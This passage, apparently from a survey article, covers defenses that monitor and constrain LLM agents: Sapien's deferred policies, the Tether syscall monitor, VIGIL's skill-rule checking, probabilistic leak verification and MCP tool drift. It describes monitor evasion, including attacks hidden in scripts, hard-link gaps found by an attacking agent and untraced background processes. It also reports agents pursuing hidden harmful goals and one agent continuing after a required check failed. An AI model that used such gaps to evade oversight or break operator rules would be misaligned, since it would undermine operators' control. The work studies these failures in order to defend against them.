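Narrow tools do not help much if the task isn't known in advance. When a user asks an agent to do the tasks on their online to-do list, those tasks might require any tool, so a policy written beforehand has to allow every tool or risk blocking a task. In one AgentDojo test, an agent failed to complete an emailed to-do list because it needed to send a reply and its allowlist left out `send_email`.

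Sapien can leave a gap in the policy and fill it during the run:

`get_page(url=LIST)@todo . defer(gen_todo)`

LIST stands for the address that the user gave. The policy works as follows:

1. The agent may only fetch that page. Sapien stores the result in the variable `todo`.
2. The agent calls a special tool to fill the gap.
3. The function `gen_todo` combines the page's text with an instruction to do the tasks on it.
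4. The policy-writing LLM turns this instruction into a new piece of policy, which Sapien inserts into the gap.

If the page contains instructions for the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of some notes, the new piece allows only two calls that change anything, each with a fixed recipient. Filling the gap took 74 to 196 seconds, depending on the model.

This method depends entirely on the source the user names, because anyone who can edit that page can influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, as if its text had been in the prompt. An attacker who can edit the page can therefore add a task without having to trick the model. In their security tests, the researchers assumed that a gap filled from attacker-controlled text would allow every tool call.

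Deferral is therefore reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but not for a page where strangers can post. A shop that told its agent to follow the instructions in a customer's email would let the customer write part of the policy. No search or proof can check those instructions in advance, because they have not been written yet. The shop can still rely on its proof about overpayments if the gateway enforces the refund table on every call, whatever instructions the agent reads.

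### Judging a command by its effects

Tether, the monitor for command-line agents by Sistla and colleagues, lets the agent run arbitrary commands and judges what they do. It checks a command in these steps:

1. **Isolate.** Tether runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary layer on top of them.
2. **Trace.** Tether records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
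3. **Infer.** Tether translates the system calls into its 11 abstract actions. For example, if a program reads one file and then writes to another, Tether infers a copy. If the program prints its output, Tether infers that the agent has read the source file.
4. **Check.** The policy allows or denies each action, and each allowed action updates the sensitivity labels.
5. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the temporary layer.

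The proxy is necessary because Tether can discard a command's file changes but cannot take back data that has left the computer. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. The command can still do something forbidden after the request is sent.

In Sistla and colleagues' example of the confidential inventory, the agent may still upload harmless status reports to an outside site. In simplified form, the rule is that the agent may upload only files with the label Public. The agent runs three commands:

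| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before → after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, site) | Public → Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory into the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public → Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, site) | Sensitive → Sensitive | Denied |

The first and third commands have the same text, so a check that reads one command at a time must allow both or deny both. Tether can tell them apart because the label follows the data. If the agent then copies a public template into a new file and uploads that file, Tether allows the upload.

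System calls do not show which data a program used, so Tether, like FORGE, assumes that anything a program writes may contain anything it has read. This leads to some wrong denials. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens secret files too, and Tether treats the agent as having read them.

### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software work in realistic production environments. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a hidden harmful goal alongside its normal task. For comparison, they also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which an LLM reviews each command. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy.

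| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmful runs blocked | LinuxArena: benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked every harmful run, while Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and blocked about a third as many benign runs as Tether. For low-stakes work, an operator might accept a few missed attacks to have fewer benign runs blocked.

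Of Tether's 74 wrong denials, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and 7 involved websites the task had not mentioned. The researchers consider these denials correct and suggest asking the user instead. The other 17 came from commands, such as the disk search, that opened secret or sensitive files. Wrong denials may be more common on unfamiliar work, because the team refined the policy through repeated tests on benchmark runs. They also set each task's labels and permitted sites from its description.

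The table covers only runs that the researchers call in scope, meaning that Tether could trace every action and its model covered what each action does. They also had to leave out runs that they could not replay fully, for instance because they could not imitate an outside service. Two other kinds of run fall outside the scope:

- **Untraced activity.** Tether stops tracing when the main command ends, so it cannot follow programs that continue in the background. It also cannot see what happens to data inside a database.
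- **Harm that depends on meaning.** An agent may be allowed to edit a program and use that permission to damage it. The system calls look the same as for a useful edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require someone or something to judge the content.

Tether can handle untraced activity by forbidding it. With rules against background programs and database connections, it could intercept another 36.3% of runs on the first benchmark and 71.5% on the second. But these rules also stop legitimate work. The refund desk keeps its records in a database, so its agent could do nothing under such a policy. A narrow tool like `edit_amount`, with the refund table enforced at the gateway, is a better control for that work.

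### Why the translation is fuzzed

The Lean proofs about Tether's policy assume that Tether infers the right actions from each command. To prove that it always does, the researchers would need an exact mathematical description of how Linux moves data. A program can copy a file with a standard command, through a chain of programs, by a direct transfer inside the kernel, or in many other ways. If Tether missed one of them, a file containing secret data could keep the label Public.

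Sistla and colleagues test the translation by fuzzing. Their program generates a random series of file operations and works out the correct labels and policy decision directly from the abstract actions. It then carries out each operation with a randomly chosen real mechanism, runs the result through Tether and compares Tether's output with the expected labels and decision. Any difference reveals a bug, but even many matches cannot prove that none remain.

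The Tether team also told an AI agent to get past the monitor using only actions within Tether's scope. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps that testing exposed. One early version, for example, did not account for hard links, which give the same file a second name. The final 0% comes from ten tasks and one attacking model, so it is weaker evidence than a proof.

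### Rules that arrive with a skill

New tools often come with their own rules. A skill, for example, is a package of instructions, scripts and tools that a company publishes for other people's agents. Its documentation may say that the agent must ask before deleting anything. Operators install many skills, and few will translate each one's rules into a checkable form by hand.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation of a skill's rules into formal ones. Its monitor turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status. An LLM then translates the rules, using only the actions and arguments that appear in the run. Before a call executes, the solver Z3 checks whether the trace, including that call, violates any rule. If it does, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which event broke which rule.

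The rules can connect two events through a shared value. In one run, an agent processed video for a self-driving car. One skill estimated the camera's movement, and another used the estimate to find moving objects. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate first, but it validated only the final result. A rule for this case has the form:

`prec(use(x), validate(x))`

It means that something must validate x before anything uses it. Validating another file does not count. At the refund desk, a similar rule could require the Supervisor to approve the same refund that the Clerk pays.

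Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It detected 69 of those and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 others. An LLM that read the whole trace detected 48 violations and wrongly flagged 5 runs. Progent, which checks each call separately, detected 40 and wrongly flagged 47.

They then examined 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside programs with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. Some faults were in the skills. A set of NVIDIA skills did not limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In other cases the agent ignored a clear rule. A Databricks skill told agents to stop if a required program was missing or out of date, but one agent carried on after the version check failed.

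VIGIL's errors have two main causes. First, it monitors tool calls but not what happens inside a script. In one run, a script archived a file and deleted the original without the integrity check that the rules required, and VIGIL detected only that the script had run. Second, the LLM can mistranslate a rule. It turned a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar into a restriction on all changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single meeting. Translation also accounts for about 4 seconds of the average 4.4-second delay per run.

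A skill's own rules offer little protection against a dishonest publisher, who can leave out the ones that matter. VIGIL therefore also accepts rules from the operator, including rules that apply across several skills.

### When the labels are uncertain

Tether starts with labels that someone has assigned to files, but a company with millions of documents may have to rely on a classifier's estimate of how sensitive each one is. A simple monitor would treat a file as sensitive whenever the estimate exceeded a threshold. It could then miss several moderate risks that each fall below the threshold but add up to a large one.

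Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the risk of the whole run instead. In their example, an agent removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and wants to send the combined file to a supplier. The chance that A is sensitive is 90%, the chance that B is sensitive is 20%, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if:

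(A is sensitive ∧ removal fails) ∨ B is sensitive

If the three events are independent, the first part has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

But the events may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, so the first part has a probability of 10%. If B is also never sensitive in those cases, the two risks add up to 30%. A company that blocks messages with a risk of 30% or more would block this one based on the worst case, but would let it through if it assumed the events were independent.

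The gap can be much larger when the agent runs the same removal tool twice. If each run fails 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both fail. But a tool that misses a certain kind of name will probably miss it both times, so the true chance could still be 10%.

Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for most runs, because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that considers facts only one at a time and in pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst case but may overestimate it.

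On two sets of agent tasks and at three risk limits, the method blocked every action whose worst-case risk was too high, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On one of the sets, the researchers also gave the same upper estimates to a simulation that assumed independence, and it caught between 83% and 96% of the actions whose worst-case risk was too high. The researchers used small tasks, for which they could calculate the exact answer, and generated the probabilities at random.

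On longer runs, the estimate can rise towards 100% as the agent combines more files, even if each file is probably harmless, and the monitor would then block nearly everything. The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier or the removal tool fail more often, but an attacker could do so by wording a document to fool the classifier. Somebody must also specify how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is impractical for scripts that an agent writes during the task.

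### Tools that change after approval

Even a narrow tool may change after the shop has approved it. Many agents get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which outside developers update frequently. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Among those with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or network address without changing any identifier. In 4.2%, requests now went to a different host. A new description may be harmless, but the registry does not record tool definitions, so users cannot check there whether the tools themselves have changed.

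Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied tool definitions directly in *SchemaCaps*. A tool's schema lists the arguments it accepts. An update to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands, added an optional argument to the command tool for choosing which shell interprets the command. Programmers would call the update compatible because all the old calls still worked, but a rule written for one shell may not restrict the same text in another.

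The refund desk would have this problem if a supplier added an optional `account` argument to `pay`. The agent could then send an approved $40 to any account without violating the rule that compares amounts.

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that connect agents to MCP tools or scan those tools. They found none that asks for approval again when a schema widens in this way, but could not determine how two of them behave. They propose asking for approval again only when the new schema accepts values the old one did not, or when a program cannot rule this out. Until someone approves the change, their proxy hides the tool from the model and blocks calls to it.

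They compared this rule with simpler ones on 604 releases of 39 server packages:

| When to ask for approval again | Requests |
|---|---|
| The change could break old calls | 617 |
| The schema may accept new values | 645 |
| The schema changes at all | 1,197 |
| The schema or description changes | 2,004 |

The first two rules interrupt people about equally often, but for different changes. The first would have silently approved 580 compatible updates, 412 of which let the tool accept something new. At least 76 of these added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Most such changes came from a few servers, so they may be rarer elsewhere.

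Comparing schemas cannot reveal a change in what a tool does with the same arguments. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that one version of a database tool changed data even in read-only mode, while a later version refused the same call. It also reports that when GitHub's server was asked to create a repository and given only a name, version 1.3 made the repository public and version 1.4 made it private. An operator who went back to the older version after a fault could therefore publish private code without changing any calls.

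A fingerprint of the tool's code, stored with each approval, can detect such changes. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends that the fingerprint also cover every package the code uses. Recording only the version number is not enough, because *ProbeID* (2026) found that three tools behaved differently after some servers were reinstalled at the same recorded versions. A publisher's signature is not enough either, because it proves where the code came from but not what the code does with data (*Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, 2026).

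A shop cannot take a fingerprint of code that runs on someone else's server. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the fingerprint of a closed-source tool covers only its public description, so a change to the code alone would go unnoticed. ProbeID instead tests the tool's behavior when the agent is about to use it. This works well for tools that always return the same output for the same input, but a weather service's output changes with the weather. Testing `pay` would require a test account at the bank, and the tool might behave differently with a real one.

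If the shop can't verify a tool, it can still limit what the tool can access. If only the gateway has the bank password, an updated reporting tool might produce a wrong report but could not pay anyone.
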